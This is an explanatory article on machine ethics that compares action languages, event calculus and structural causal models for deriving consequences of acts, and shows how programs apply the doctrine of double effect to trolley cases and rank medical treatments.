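# Action languages and causal models in automated ethical judgement

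## Actions, effects and moral rules: the basic ideas

Machine ethics, also known as computational ethics, is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with writing moral rules in a form that a computer can apply. Many of those rules judge an act at least partly by its consequences. The simplest is "choose the act with the best outcome". Before a program can apply it, someone has to describe how the relevant part of the world works, and the program has to derive from that description what each available act would cause. Researchers have mostly used two kinds of formal description for this purpose. An action language is a formal language for stating when actions are possible and which properties of the world they change. A structural causal model is a set of variables, with an equation for each dependent variable that determines its value from the values of other variables.

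A good deal of early work skipped the derivation. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, describe two shortcuts. Some programmers write the moral result straight into the action, so that "pull the lever" has "one person dies" among its built-in effects. Pulling a lever is then represented as much the same kind of act as shooting someone, purely because of how the programmer wrote it down. Others compare the world before the act with the world after it and attribute every difference to the agent. If a hitman shoots one of the people on a railway track before the agent diverts the train, the comparison attributes that death to the agent too.

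Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, make a related criticism of a program by Pereira and Saptawijaya, in which the rules labelled each killing in advance as intentional or unintentional. A ban on intentional killing then gave the expected verdicts, but the programmer had already done the moral reasoning and had to repeat it for every new case. Berreby and colleagues wanted a model of the world that contained no ethics, with a separate layer of moral rules on top.

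### A heater, described as an action

Take a care robot that switches on a heater in a cold room, after which the room warms. In the notation that Gelfond and Lifschitz set out in *Action Languages*, one could write:

```
switch_on causes heater_on
nonexecutable switch_on if ¬beside_heater
caused room_warm if heater_on ∧ ¬window_open
inertial heater_on, ¬heater_on, room_warm, ¬room_warm, ...
```

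Here `switch_on` is an action. The other names stand for fluents, which are properties of the world that can change over time, and ¬ means "not". The top line gives the action's effect. The line below it gives a precondition, which is that the robot must be standing next to a switch to press it. The line about warmth contains no action and holds at all times, no matter who turned the heater on. The `inertial` line lists all four fluents and makes each one keep its value until something changes it.

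Four true-or-false fluents allow sixteen combinations, and the line about warmth excludes the two in which the heater is on, the window is shut and the room is cold, leaving fourteen possible states. The description defines what Gelfond and Lifschitz call a transition system, a graph whose points are states and whose arrows are labelled with the actions that lead from one state to another. A program follows the arrow to find out what an action brings about. From the state where the robot stands beside the heater, the heater is off, the window is shut and the room is cold, the arrow for `switch_on` leads to a state where the heater is on and the room is warm. The robot is still beside the heater, and the window is still shut.

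Those last two facts would not follow in ordinary logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of an object that someone paints blue and then moves to the garden. The rules "painting a thing blue makes it blue" and "moving a thing to the garden puts it in the garden" do not imply that the object in the garden is blue, because they do not rule out that moving it changed its colour. One can add a statement for each non-effect (moving leaves colour alone, painting leaves position alone), but with M actions and N properties this takes almost M × N statements, which is known as the frame problem. A household robot with 50 actions and 200 fluents would need close to 10,000 such statements.

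People instead rely on the common-sense law of inertia, a rule of thumb that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because there a new premise can only add conclusions, never remove them, and inertia has exceptions that nobody can list beforehand, such as moving the object into a pot of paint. Researchers therefore built "non-monotonic" logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. This took a long time, and some natural first attempts gave absurd answers on very simple stories, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

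Language A, the simplest of the three languages that matter here, solves it in one line. Write *s* for the state before the action *A*, *s′* for the state after it, and *E(A, s)* for the effects that the description lists for *A* in *s*. Then *s′* must satisfy

*E(A, s) ⊆ s′ ⊆ E(A, s) ∪ s*

The left half requires every listed effect to hold in the new state. The right half limits the new state to listed effects and facts that already held. Since a state gives every fluent exactly one value, any fluent the action does not affect keeps its old value.

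Language A cannot express the law about warmth, though. Someone using it would have to write "`switch_on` causes `room_warm` if the window is shut", repeat the rule for a timer that turns on the same heater, and add that shutting the window warms the room if the heater is already running. This is a harmless example of the shortcut that Sarmiento and colleagues object to. Language B can derive indirect effects because it adds static laws, which hold in every state. The new state contains the action's direct effects, the facts that inertia preserves, and whatever the static laws yield from those together.

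Language C, the source of the notation above, makes inertia optional. Gelfond and Lifschitz give the example of a paper cup with a hole in it, which is empty unless someone has just filled it. Warmth in the heater description should not be inertial either. If we add an action that turns the heater off, the room still stays warm forever, because inertia preserves the warmth and no rule ends it. Replacing inertia for that fluent with `default ¬room_warm` makes the room cold whenever nothing is warming it.

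Part of the frame problem remains unsolved. The philosopher Jerry Fodor invented the "fridgeon", defined as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. If being a fridgeon counts as a property, flicking one switch changes an astronomical number of things, and it is no longer true that most actions leave most things unchanged. Inertia therefore works only with a sensible choice of fluents, and whoever writes the description has to make that choice without help from the logic. A more everyday example is a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard and updates the cup's position. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too, but a description that doesn't include spoons can't represent this.

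### The same heater as equations

A structural causal model of the robot and the heater needs five variables, each either 1 (yes) or 0 (no): *B* for the robot being beside the heater, *S* for the robot pressing the switch, *W* for the window being open, *H* for the heater being on and *R* for the room being warm. Two equations connect them:

*H = B × S*

*R = H × (1 − W)*

The pattern follows the gas grill example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), where the flame equals the gas level times the igniter. *B*, *S* and *W* are exogenous, meaning that their values come from outside the model. *H* and *R* are endogenous, meaning that the equations determine their values. When *B* = 1, *S* = 1 and *W* = 0, the heater is on and the room is warm.

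Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, compare the equals sign in such a model to an assignment in a programming language: the right-hand side determines the left-hand side, but not the reverse. This direction matters when someone intervenes on a variable, which means setting it by hand, overriding its equation and leaving all the other equations in place. Suppose that a fuse blows at the moment the robot presses the switch. We replace *H = B × S* with *H* = 0 and solve again. The room's equation now gives 0 × 1 = 0, so the room stays cold, while *S* remains 1 because the robot did press the switch. The calculation supports the counterfactual "if the heater had not come on, the room would have stayed cold", and so makes the heater a but-for cause of the warmth, something without which the outcome would not have occurred. Changes pass only forwards through the equations, so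 if someone chills the room by other means, setting *R* to 0, the heater is still on.

The two descriptions agree on the simple story but differ in what they leave out. The equations do not include time. To track whether the heater is still on an hour later, a modeller has to add a variable for each moment and equations that carry the value forward. Halpern and Pearl mention time-stamping events as a general way to keep a model free of loops. The frame problem hardly arises within the equations, because each equation depends only on the variables that appear in it, and the model treats everything outside it as fixed, like the oxygen that the gas grill needs. The equations also have no preconditions. When the robot is on the other side of the room, the action description has no arrow for `switch_on`, while the equations allow *B* = 0 with *S* = 1, and the heater stays off.

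The action description can handle some "what if" questions but not others. Gelfond and Lifschitz define a query language for asking what would have followed if the agent had acted differently at any stage of a sequence of events. The language has no query for a heater that fails to start after a successful press of the switch, because no arrow in the graph leads to that outcome. The modeller would have to add the blown fuse to the description, which an intervention on *H* does not require.

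### Where the tools came from

Most of these ideas go back to the situation calculus of McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted a program that could decide what to do by proving that a strategy would reach its goal. A "situation" is the complete state of the universe at an instant, and a fluent is a function that takes a situation and returns a value, such as whether it is raining at a given place. The expression *result(p, σ, s)* stands for the situation that follows when person *p* carries out action *σ* in situation *s*. One of their sample laws already includes both preconditions and an effect. If a person is at a safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results from opening it with that key.

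Kowalski and Sergot introduced the event calculus in *A logic-based calculus of events* (1986), with databases and story understanding in mind. Its basic unit is the event rather than the whole situation. Events start and end fluents, which otherwise persist, and a program can revise its record of the past when it receives a late report of an event. Gelfond and Lifschitz introduced the action language A in 1993, and Giunchiglia and Lifschitz proposed C in 1998. Structural equations developed separately, in statistics. Halpern and Pearl trace them to the geneticist Sewall Wright in the 1920s and credit the framework they use to Pearl's work in the 1990s.

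To run an action description, researchers often translate it into answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming whose solver returns the consistent sets of conclusions that a set of rules supports. Two rules are enough for the persistence of the heater:

```
on(T+1) :- switch_on(T).
on(T+1) :- on(T), not switch_off(T).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and `T` is a moment in time. The heater is on at the next moment if the robot switches it on now, or if it is on now and nobody switches it off. Here `not` is negation as failure, so `not switch_off(T)` succeeds when the program cannot derive `switch_off(T)`. If the program's only fact is that the robot switches the heater on at moment 1, it derives that the heater is on at moment 2 and every later moment it covers. Adding the fact that someone switches the heater off at moment 3 removes the conclusions for moment 4 onward, as the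 law of inertia requires.

Lifschitz, in *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming*, explains how to decide which sets of conclusions count. Guess a set of facts. Strike out every rule with a condition `not X` where X is in the guess, and delete the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules. Then derive everything that the surviving rules yield. If the result is exactly the guess, the guess is an answer set. The philosopher Kit Fine, who reached the idea independently, called such a guess a "happy hypothesis", one that makes itself true. Some programs have no answer set, for instance the lone rule "p if not p". Others have several:

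```
press :- not wait.
wait :- not press.
```

This pair has two answer sets, one in which the robot presses the switch and one in which it waits. This is useful in machine ethics because a solver can list each of an agent's options with the consequences that the rest of the program derives from it.

### Moral rules and two test cases

A utilitarian rule compares those consequences by their utility, a number for how good or bad an outcome is. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) describes act utilitarianism as the view that an action is obligatory if and only if it produces the most utility among the competing actions. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel) instead calls an option permissible, meaning the rule does not forbid it, if no alternative has a higher total utility. The two definitions differ when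 options tie for the highest total. If a warm room is worth 5 to the person in it and the electricity costs 1, pressing the switch scores 4 and waiting scores 0, so the robot should press the switch.

In duty-based, or deontological, ethics, some principles apply whatever the consequences. Under the rule "never run an appliance that the resident has told you to leave alone", pressing the switch may be forbidden even at a score of 4. Applying that rule takes little causal reasoning, but other duties require a lot, such as Immanuel Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means. A program can apply Kant's principle only if it can tell what serves as a means to what, and Sarmiento and colleagues point out that this is a causal question.

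The doctrine of double effect combines both sorts of consideration, and it has become the standard exercise for programs of this kind. It concerns acts that have a good effect and a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence provided that the killing is not what the person intends and the force is no more than necessary. Joseph Mangan's formulation of 1949 sets four conditions, all of which the act must meet:

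1. The act in itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

A programmer has to decide how to interpret the wording. For the fourth condition, Berreby and colleagues require the good effect to be at least equivalent to the bad, Lindner and colleagues require the total utility of the act's consequences to be above zero, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require the net utility to exceed a chosen positive threshold. An act that ends one life and saves another passes the first test but fails the other two.

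Two cases illustrate the conditions. In the switch case, a runaway train is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the push case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge over the track, so that the train hits him and stops. The switch case is adapted from Foot (1967), *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, where the driver of a runaway tram makes the choice. Judith Jarvis Thomson later added the bystander and the push case.

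Most people who hear the stories accept throwing the switch and reject the push. A utilitarian count cannot distinguish the two acts, since each leaves one person dead and five alive, and neither can a program that only compares the world before with the world after. The acts differ in how they save the five. The death on the side track contributes nothing to the rescue, since the five would be just as safe if that track were empty. On the bridge, the train stops only because it hits the man. The push therefore violates the third condition. Berreby and colleagues hold that it also violates the second, because a bystander who needs the collision intends it. They count pushing as indifferent in itself, unlike lying or stealing, so it does not violate the first.

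This match with common opinion is the main reason for using the doctrine, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite experiments in which many participants' choices fitted it regardless of their backgrounds. Philosophers agree less about the trolley cases. Thomson argued in 2008 that the bystander should not throw the switch after all. Some strict defenders of double effect, including Elizabeth Anscombe, have denied that it permits turning the trolley onto the one person. Alison McIntyre has denied that the doctrine explains why switching is permissible. A program that returns "switch permitted, push forbidden" therefore reproduces a widespread judgement that may or may not be correct.

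Researchers disagree about how a program should trace an outcome back to an action. Berreby and colleagues follow a chain of events in which an action changes some fluents and those fluents trigger further events. They attribute a harm to the agent if the chain leads back to the agent's action. Sarmiento and colleagues work in the same tradition and add Richard Wright's NESS test to handle harms that had more than one sufficient cause. The test counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Lindner and colleagues compute counterfactuals by intervening on structural models that also list the agent's intentions and the utility of each outcome. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think that a moral verdict also requires a representation of the agent's mind, so they add operators for knowledge, belief, desire and intention to the event calculus.

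## Working out consequences with an action language

Berreby and colleagues built their program in response to an earlier one. In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, Pereira and Saptawijaya (2007) took six versions of the trolley problem, along with most people's verdict on each, and wrote a separate model for every version. In the switch model, a rule attaches the label `ni_kill`, for a killing that is not intentional, to a death that follows from redirecting the train. In the push model, the corresponding rule attaches `i_kill`, for an intentional killing, to a death in which a human being stops the train. Another rule discards any option that ends in `i_kill`, and a preference for fewer deaths decides among the remaining options. The results matched majority opinion in all six cases. The program also gave the right result in a variant where a heavy rock stands on the bridge beside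 the man, choosing to push the rock.

The match proves little, because the labels determine it. If someone swaps them, the program approves the push and rejects the switch, and nothing else in it conflicts with the change. Berreby and colleagues object that the conditions of the push rule, `human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N)`, do not indicate whether the killing is intentional. That is a little harsh, since `stop_train(X)` does record that the man's body stops the train, which makes him a means. But the programmer still has to supply the step from that fact to the label. Pereira and Saptawijaya, whose ultimate goal was a general framework for modelling morality, later turned to counterfactuals.

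Two other shortcuts mentioned earlier are writing a death into the effects of pulling a lever and comparing the first state with the last. Both give the right number of deaths in a story with one agent, one decision and an outcome that is certain, and Sarmiento and colleagues think this is why they have seemed good enough. The hitman example showed that comparing states can blame the wrong person, and such mistakes become unavoidable once several agents can act on the same world. The remedy is to state that the lever moves the train, and to describe separately what a moving train does to people.

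### The railway as a set of events

Berreby and colleagues wrote their description in a version of the event calculus to which they had added automatic events. An automatic event needs only its preconditions, while an action also needs an agent who chooses it. They divided the track into numbered sections and put the train on section 0 of the main track, the five workmen on section 4, one person on section 3 of the side track and an onlooker on the bridge. Throwing the switch and pushing the onlooker are both possible in this setting, so one description covers both cases.

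| Event | Kind | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| `switch` | action | train on main 0 | train on side 0 and not on main 0 |
| `push` | action | onlooker on the bridge | onlooker on main 2 |
| `run` | automatic | train on some section | train on the next section of that track |
| `crash` | automatic | train and people on the same section | people not alive, train no longer on that section |

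Only `crash` affects whether someone is alive; the two actions do not. The same `crash` rule covers the workmen, the person on the side track and the onlooker. When a crash and a run are both possible, the crash has priority, so the train stops. The train's position is a non-inertial fluent, which lasts for one moment unless an event renews it. The people's positions, and whether they are alive, persist by inertia.

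Automatic events are also useful for accidents that nobody would think to list among an action's effects. Sarmiento and colleagues, who call them exogenous events, give the example of someone who presses a light switch and starts a fire because the circuit is faulty. It would be strange to include "starts a fire" in a general description of light switches. The outbreak of the fire can instead be a separate event that requires a faulty circuit and a pressed switch. This keeps the description of the switch general and still connects the press to the fire.

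Three rules, which share the name `Consequence`, pick out what follows from what:

1. A fluent is a consequence of an event if the event has it as an effect, the event occurs and the fluent holds at the next moment.
2. An event is a consequence of a fluent if the event needed that fluent, the fluent held and the event occurred.
3. Whatever is a consequence of a consequence is a consequence too, so links join into chains of any length.

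A chain therefore alternates between events that actually happened and fluents that actually held, and it does not depend on what would have happened otherwise. If Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw another, the chain runs from Suzy's throw to the broken glass, and Billy's readiness makes no difference.

Here is what the program derives for each action, moment by moment.

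| Moment | The agent throws the switch | The agent pushes the onlooker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the train moves to side 0 | the onlooker lands on main 2; the train runs to main 1 |
| 1 | the train runs to side 1 | the train runs to main 2 |
| 2 | the train runs to side 2 | the train hits the onlooker, who dies; the train stops |
| 3 | the train runs to side 3 | |
| 4 | the train hits the one person, who dies; the train stops | |

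In both columns, a chain connects the agent to a death. Throwing the switch puts the train on side 0, which lets it run to side 1, and so on to the crash at moment 4. Pushing the onlooker puts him on main 2, which is a precondition of the crash at moment 2. So the `Consequence` rules alone cannot distinguish the two cases. The cases differ in how the five survive, and their survival is the absence of an event, the crash on main 4.

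### A crash that did not happen

A programmer could deal with this by simulating the story with and without the action and comparing the two. In answer set programming that means further processing after the solver has finished, so Berreby and colleagues looked for a definition that works inside a single run. They hold that an event E1 prevents an event E2 if three conditions are met:

- (a) E1 ends a fluent that E2 needs, either directly or further back along a chain that would lead to E2.
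- (b) Everything else that E2 needs holds.
- (c) E2 does not occur.

To apply condition (a), the program needs links that never became actual. A second set of rules, `HypConsequence`, provides them by connecting events and fluents as the `Consequence` rules do, but without requiring that anything occurs or holds. For example, these rules hypothetically link a train on main 0 to a train on main 4 through four runs, even if the train never goes there. Condition (b) keeps the program from counting an outcome as prevented when it would not have happened anyway, as when someone stops a car but there was nobody on the road to hit.

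In the switch case, the agent's action ends the fluent "train on main 0", which is linked to "train on main 4", which the crash with the five needs. The crash also needs the five to be on main 4, and they are. It does not occur. All three conditions hold, and the program derives

```
prevents(switch, crash(group1, main(4)))
```

where `group1` is the five workmen. The later crash on the side track prevents nothing, because the side track does not lead to the five.

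The push ends no fluent that the crash with the five needs. All it does is put a man on the track. What ends the train's journey is the collision with him on main 2, so here the program derives

```
prevents(crash(group3, main(2)), crash(group1, main(4)))
```

where `group3` is the onlooker. The rescue runs through his death. One of the moral rules on top of the description forbids an action that leads to a bad event which in turn prevents another bad event, and the push breaks it. Nobody has marked the push as an intentional killing or the man as a means. The program works that out from which event stopped the train.

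The best argument for tracing events is that the same rules then apply to new stories. In one of Pereira and Saptawijaya's six cases, the side track loops back to the main track, and the five are safe only because the man on the loop stops the train. Most people judge throwing the switch impermissible there. To represent the loop, a modeller needs to add only one rule, that a train leaving side 3 arrives on main 3. The crash with the man then ends a fluent linked to "train on main 4", so it prevents the crash with the five, and throwing the switch becomes impermissible. Pereira and Saptawijaya had to build a new model for this case and label the killing in it.

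In a harder case, a man stands on the loop in front of a heavy object that would stop the train even if he were not there. Most people accept throwing the switch. The 2015 rules forbid it because their `crash` event stops the train whoever it hits, so the man's death again appears to save the five. The modeller would have to rewrite `crash` so that a heavy object stops a train but a person does not, and then add an exception for the heavy man on the bridge. With event tracing, the programmer does not have to supply the moral label but must still model the physics correctly, and in trolley cases the verdict often depends on a small physical detail.

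Condition (b) is also weaker than Berreby and colleagues intended, because it does not guarantee that the harm would have happened without the act, although they say it does. If a sixth person is on section 2 of the main track and nobody touches the switch, the train hits that person and stops, and the five are safe. But if the agent throws the switch, the rules imply that this prevented the crash with the five as well as the crash with the sixth person. The rules check the conditions for the final crash at the place where it would happen, but not whether something would have stopped the train on its way there. *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) added counterfactual tests that rerun the scenario without the act, and these would catch the mistake.

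The hitman example exposes a different gap. The program treats the five workmen as one group, so a workman shot by the hitman would need his own `alive` fluent. With that added, event tracing gives the right answer, because his death follows from the shot and no chain of events leads to it from the switch. But if the hitman shoots the person on the side track, the train still hits the body, `crash` still has "not alive" among its effects, and "not alive" holds at the next moment. The `Consequence` rule requires nothing more, so the death counts as a consequence of throwing the switch even though the shot caused it.

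Sarmiento and colleagues close this gap by separating an event's listed effects from its actual effects. If *e* is an event, *S* the state in which it occurs and *eff(e)* its listed effects, then

*actualEff(e, S) = { l ∈ eff(e) : l ∉ S }*

They include only effects that did not already hold. In their example, a person presses a switch when the light is already on. The press is recorded, but it did not turn on the light. Similarly, a crash does not kill a man who is already dead. Their language also allows several events at once, so the hitman and the person at the switch can act at the same time, whereas the 2015 program allows at most one automatic event at a time.

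Another oddity in the published trace of the switch case is that the train is in two places for one moment. At moment 0 it moves to the side track, but the ordinary `run` event is also possible, so it runs to section 1 of the main track too. The limit on automatic events then halts the copy on the main track. Similarly, the pushed onlooker never leaves the bridge, because `push` puts him on the track without ending the fluent that has him on the bridge. Neither slip changes a verdict. Both happen because the description has no law that a thing can only be in one place at a time, which is the kind of static law that language B provides.

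### Standing by, and other people's choices

The 2015 program makes the agent choose exactly one of `push` and `switch`. It does not allow the agent to do nothing, which many people would consider the natural alternative. The 2018 paper adds this option and also lets agents carry out plans of several actions.

In the new version, an omission occurs when an action is possible, no event with priority displaces it, and the agent does not perform it. Each omission belongs to a particular action, so someone who watches a child drown and could have jumped in, thrown a rope or phoned for help is responsible for three omissions rather than one. A person who cannot reach the pond has not omitted to jump in. To stop the same omission from recurring at every moment, the program treats an action as unavailable immediately after the agent omits it.

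Omissions leave the world as it was, so Berreby and colleagues assign them effects, for causal purposes only, to let a causal chain pass through them. These effects are the reverse of the action's effects. Turning off a light ends "light on", so omitting to turn it off counts as bringing about the fact that the light is still on. In the railway case, omitting `switch` counts as bringing about the fact that the train is on main 0, and a chain runs from there to the crash with the five. The bystander who leaves the switch alone therefore causes five deaths, in the program's sense of "causes". The moral rules determine whether killing five people is worse than letting them die, and they can be written either way because the program records which of the two occurred.

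The ability to distinguish acts from omissions is one of the main reasons for preferring events to structural equations. In an equation model, throwing the switch and not throwing it are the values 1 and 0 of the same variable. *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality* (Batusov and Soutchanski, 2018) criticises such models for representing the presence and absence of an event in the same way, and attributes this to their lack of any mechanism for change over time. *On the Semantics of Actual Causality in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance) also finds the equations' treatment of action and change too simple. An equation modeller could add a separate label for omissions, but it would be one more thing to supply, whereas an event description yields omissions from preconditions it already contains.

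The 2018 paper also divides causal relations into four kinds, based on whether the outcome happens or fails to happen and whether it is an automatic event or a volition (the paper's word for an agent's action or omission).

| | The outcome is an automatic event | The outcome is an agent's action or omission |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier event helps to bring it about | causes | enables |
| The earlier event stops it | prevents | excludes |

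Suppose John tells Pat where Sam is, and Pat then harms Sam. John's remark satisfies a precondition of Pat's action, namely that Pat knows where Sam is. But preconditions are never enough for an action, because somebody must also choose to perform it. Pat makes that choice, so John *enables* what Pat does. No further choice comes between Pat's action and Sam's injury, so Pat *causes* the injury.

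Only `causes` extends along a chain of events. If one event causes a second, and the second causes, enables, prevents or excludes a third, then the first has that same relation to the third. Enabling does not extend in this way, so the program derives no relation between John's remark and Sam's injury. Berreby and colleagues left it this way because they did not want to settle philosophical questions by default. For instance, they leave open what to call an event that enables an action which then prevents something.

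Enabling still matters morally. Someone who knowingly hands a cocktail to an alcoholic is to blame even if the alcoholic puts it down, although the alcoholic may then deserve credit. The program can represent both the blame and the credit, because handing over the cocktail enables the alcoholic to refrain as well as to drink. By contrast, if John had hidden Sam where Pat could not find him, John would have excluded both Pat's attack and Pat's refraining from it, so Pat could claim no credit for leaving Sam alone.

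Legal theorists disagree about people in John's position. Michael Moore, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré hold that a person who merely enables someone else's wrong does not cause it, while John Gardner holds that complicity in a wrong is a cause of it. Berreby and colleagues show that adding a single rule gives Gardner's view. Under this rule, an event that enables a choice also causes whatever that choice causes, so John causes Sam's injury.

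They present this as a sign of the framework's flexibility. It is one, but it also makes it harder to maintain that the causal layer contains no ethics. Moore and Gardner agree on every fact about John, Pat and Sam but disagree about liability, and the program's answer to "did John cause it?" depends on which side the programmer takes.

The modeller also decides which events are automatic and which are choices. In *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d'évaluation d'actions selon différents principes éthiques* (2018), Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia describe a doctor who can give patients a treatment that kills some of them and then transplant their livers into others. They model the transplants as automatic events, and explain that this makes the doctor's later decisions part of the choice of treatment. Under the four-way scheme, giving the treatment therefore causes the transplants. If a separate surgeon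 decided whether to perform the transplants, giving the treatment would only enable them.

### Fixed steps, certain effects and the status of omissions

In both papers, time passes in discrete steps and effects are certain. In the trolley description, a train that meets a person always kills that person, and the description cannot represent a one-in-three chance that the driver brakes. When two incompatible events could occur at the same moment, the modeller must say which has priority, so that each scenario has exactly one course. Berreby and colleagues mention that giving two events priority over each other would produce an answer set for each order, but they leave this for later work. In their medical example, they avoid chance by turning percentages into numbers of patients. The 100 patients form 20 groups of five, and the modeller fixes in advance which variant of the disease each group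 has.

Sarmiento and colleagues defend the assumptions as reasonable for a tool meant to support decisions, and point out that many causal puzzles remain even under them. They also criticise the field for studying problems whose outcomes are certain, which they call far from the real world, but outcomes are certain in their own language too. Researchers using the situation calculus have since tried to relax each assumption. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) deals with actions that can have more than one outcome, and *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) deals with worlds that change continuously as well as in steps.

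Treating omissions as events is more contentious. Berreby and colleagues say they do not mean to support any philosophical account of omissions, and that they tie each omission to an action to avoid "negative events". They cite Varzi's *Omissions and Causal Explanations* (2007), among other works, on the trouble with negative events, but Varzi's argument also counts against their solution.

Varzi's example is a boy, Johnny, who fails to turn off the gas. Sally turns on the light and the house explodes. Johnny's failure can't be whatever he did instead, because he ate a sandwich and read a book, and neither of those blows up a house. Varzi concludes that "Johnny's failure to turn off the gas caused an explosion" is strictly false, because its subject refers to nothing. It is true that there was an explosion *because* Johnny didn't turn off the gas, but that sentence explains the explosion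 by what was missing from its history. The cause was Sally's turning on the light. In the 2018 program, Johnny's omission is an event that brings about the fact that the gas is still on, so the program derives the sentence Varzi rejects, that the omission caused the explosion.

There is also a good case for counting omissions as causes. Bernstein, in *The Metaphysics of Omissions* (2015), compares an agent who kills civilians by pressing a lever that detonates a weapon with an agent who kills them by failing to press a lever that would have stopped the detonation. The omission predicts and explains the deaths as well as the action does, and the two agents are equally responsible. A program that attributed deaths only to actions would not hold the second agent responsible. Bernstein also observes that omissions fit easily into theories that define causes counterfactually, but not into theories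 on which a cause passes something on to its effect, since an absence has nothing to pass on. Tracing chains of events has the same difficulty, because if omissions are not events, a chain that leads back to Johnny has no first event.

If omissions count as causes, there are far too many causes. Suppose a gardener does not water a plant and it dies. The plant would have lived if the gardener had watered it, but it would also have lived if the Queen of England had. In *Causing and Nothingness*, Helen Beebee uses such cases to defend her view that absences are never causes against the charge that it defies common sense. It is common sense to blame the person who should have closed the fire doors, but also to deny that a stranger across the city caused the fire by not closing them, and her view matches common sense about the stranger.

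The 2018 rules exclude the stranger and the Queen, provided the modeller has made being near the doors or the plant a precondition of the action, but they do not exclude a neighbour who walks past the plant with a full watering can. Sarah McGrath has proposed that whether an omission is a cause depends on norms. On her view, only the gardener's omission is a cause, because only the gardener promised to water the plant. Berreby and colleagues cannot adopt this proposal without putting promises and duties into the causal rules, which they set out to keep free of ethics. In their program, the gardener and the neighbour both cause the plant's death, and any difference between them has to come from the moral rules.

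## From a chain of events to a moral verdict

Once a program has traced a death back to an act, it still needs moral rules to decide whether the act was wrong. *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) describes a way to apply several moral theories to the same account of the facts, so that a user can compare their verdicts. The test case is a doctor who has three experimental treatments for a disease that is harrowing to live with. The results for every 100 patients are as follows.

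| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Thirty of the 50 patients Gamma cures survive only because each receives an organ from one of the 30 people the treatment kills.

### Four layers

The framework consists of four models, and the later ones work on what the earlier ones produce.

| Model | What it takes in | What it passes on |
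|---|---|---|
| Action model | the act, the starting situation and a description of events | the events that occur and the fluents that hold at each moment |
| Causal model | that record and the description of events | the causal links between events |
| Model of the Good | values or rights, their weights, and which events respect or violate them | a score for each event |
| Model of the Right | the causal links and, for some principles, the scores or the act's aims | a verdict on each act: permissible or impermissible |

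The first two models contain no ethics and use the event calculus and the chain-tracing rules of the 2015 trolley program. The division between the other two comes from moral philosophy, where a theory of the good is about which outcomes are worth having and a theory of the right is about which acts a person may perform. Utilitarians derive their theory of the right from their theory of the good. A plain ban on killing needs no theory of the good, because the causal links are enough to show whether an act kills.

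The action model simulates each treatment separately. Giving Alpha sets off three automatic events, in which 15 patients recover, 20 die and 65 stay as they were. Beta's deaths have no further effects, but Gamma's 30 deaths benefit 30 other patients, and this benefit is the precondition for a second round of cures. The causal model therefore links giving Gamma to the deaths, and the deaths to 30 of the cures.

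Because the layers are separate, a user can replace one and keep the rest. In their 2018 French version, Berreby and colleagues suggest that a planning program could handle the simulation, or a probabilistic program could handle the causal reasoning, as long as the output kept the same format. They also found that their examples ran 8 to 14 times faster when they executed the models one after another instead of as a single large program.

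### Scoring what happens

The model of the Good needs at least one value or right. If the user supplies a value, such as helpfulness, an event is good when it displays that value, bad when it displays the opposite, and neutral otherwise. The framework multiplies the number of people the event affects by the weight of the group they belong to and the weight of the value. A user might give children more weight than adults, or helpfulness more weight than politeness. An event's score is the sum of these products for everything good about it, minus the sum for everything bad. An act's total is the sum of its consequences' scores.

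Suppose that the doctor cares only about helpfulness, with a weight of 1, and gives every patient a weight of 1. Curing people is helpful, killing them is the opposite, and leaving them unchanged is neither. The totals are:

- Alpha: 15 − 20 = −5
- Beta: 30 − 25 = 5
- Gamma: 20 + 30 − 30 = 20

Act utilitarianism picks Gamma. These totals give a death the same weight as a cure, which many doctors would reject, but the framework lets a user give deaths more weight. If a death counts as much as *k* cures, Gamma's total is 50 − 30*k* and Alpha's is 15 − 20*k*, so Alpha scores higher than Gamma when *k* exceeds 3.5. Beta doesn't come first at any value of *k*.

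Now replace helpfulness with the right to life, again with a weight of 1. The framework treats rights differently from values. An event that involves people is bad if it violates the right and good if it does not, with nothing in between. Leaving a patient ill respects the patient's right to life, so it earns as much as a cure:

- Alpha: 15 + 65 − 20 = 60
- Beta: 30 + 45 − 25 = 50
- Gamma: 20 + 30 + 20 − 30 = 40

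Each patient adds 1 by surviving and subtracts 1 by dying, so the total is always 100 minus twice the number of deaths, regardless of cures. Act utilitarianism now amounts to minimising deaths, and its verdict switches from Gamma to Alpha, although the simulation, the causal links and the utilitarian rule are unchanged.

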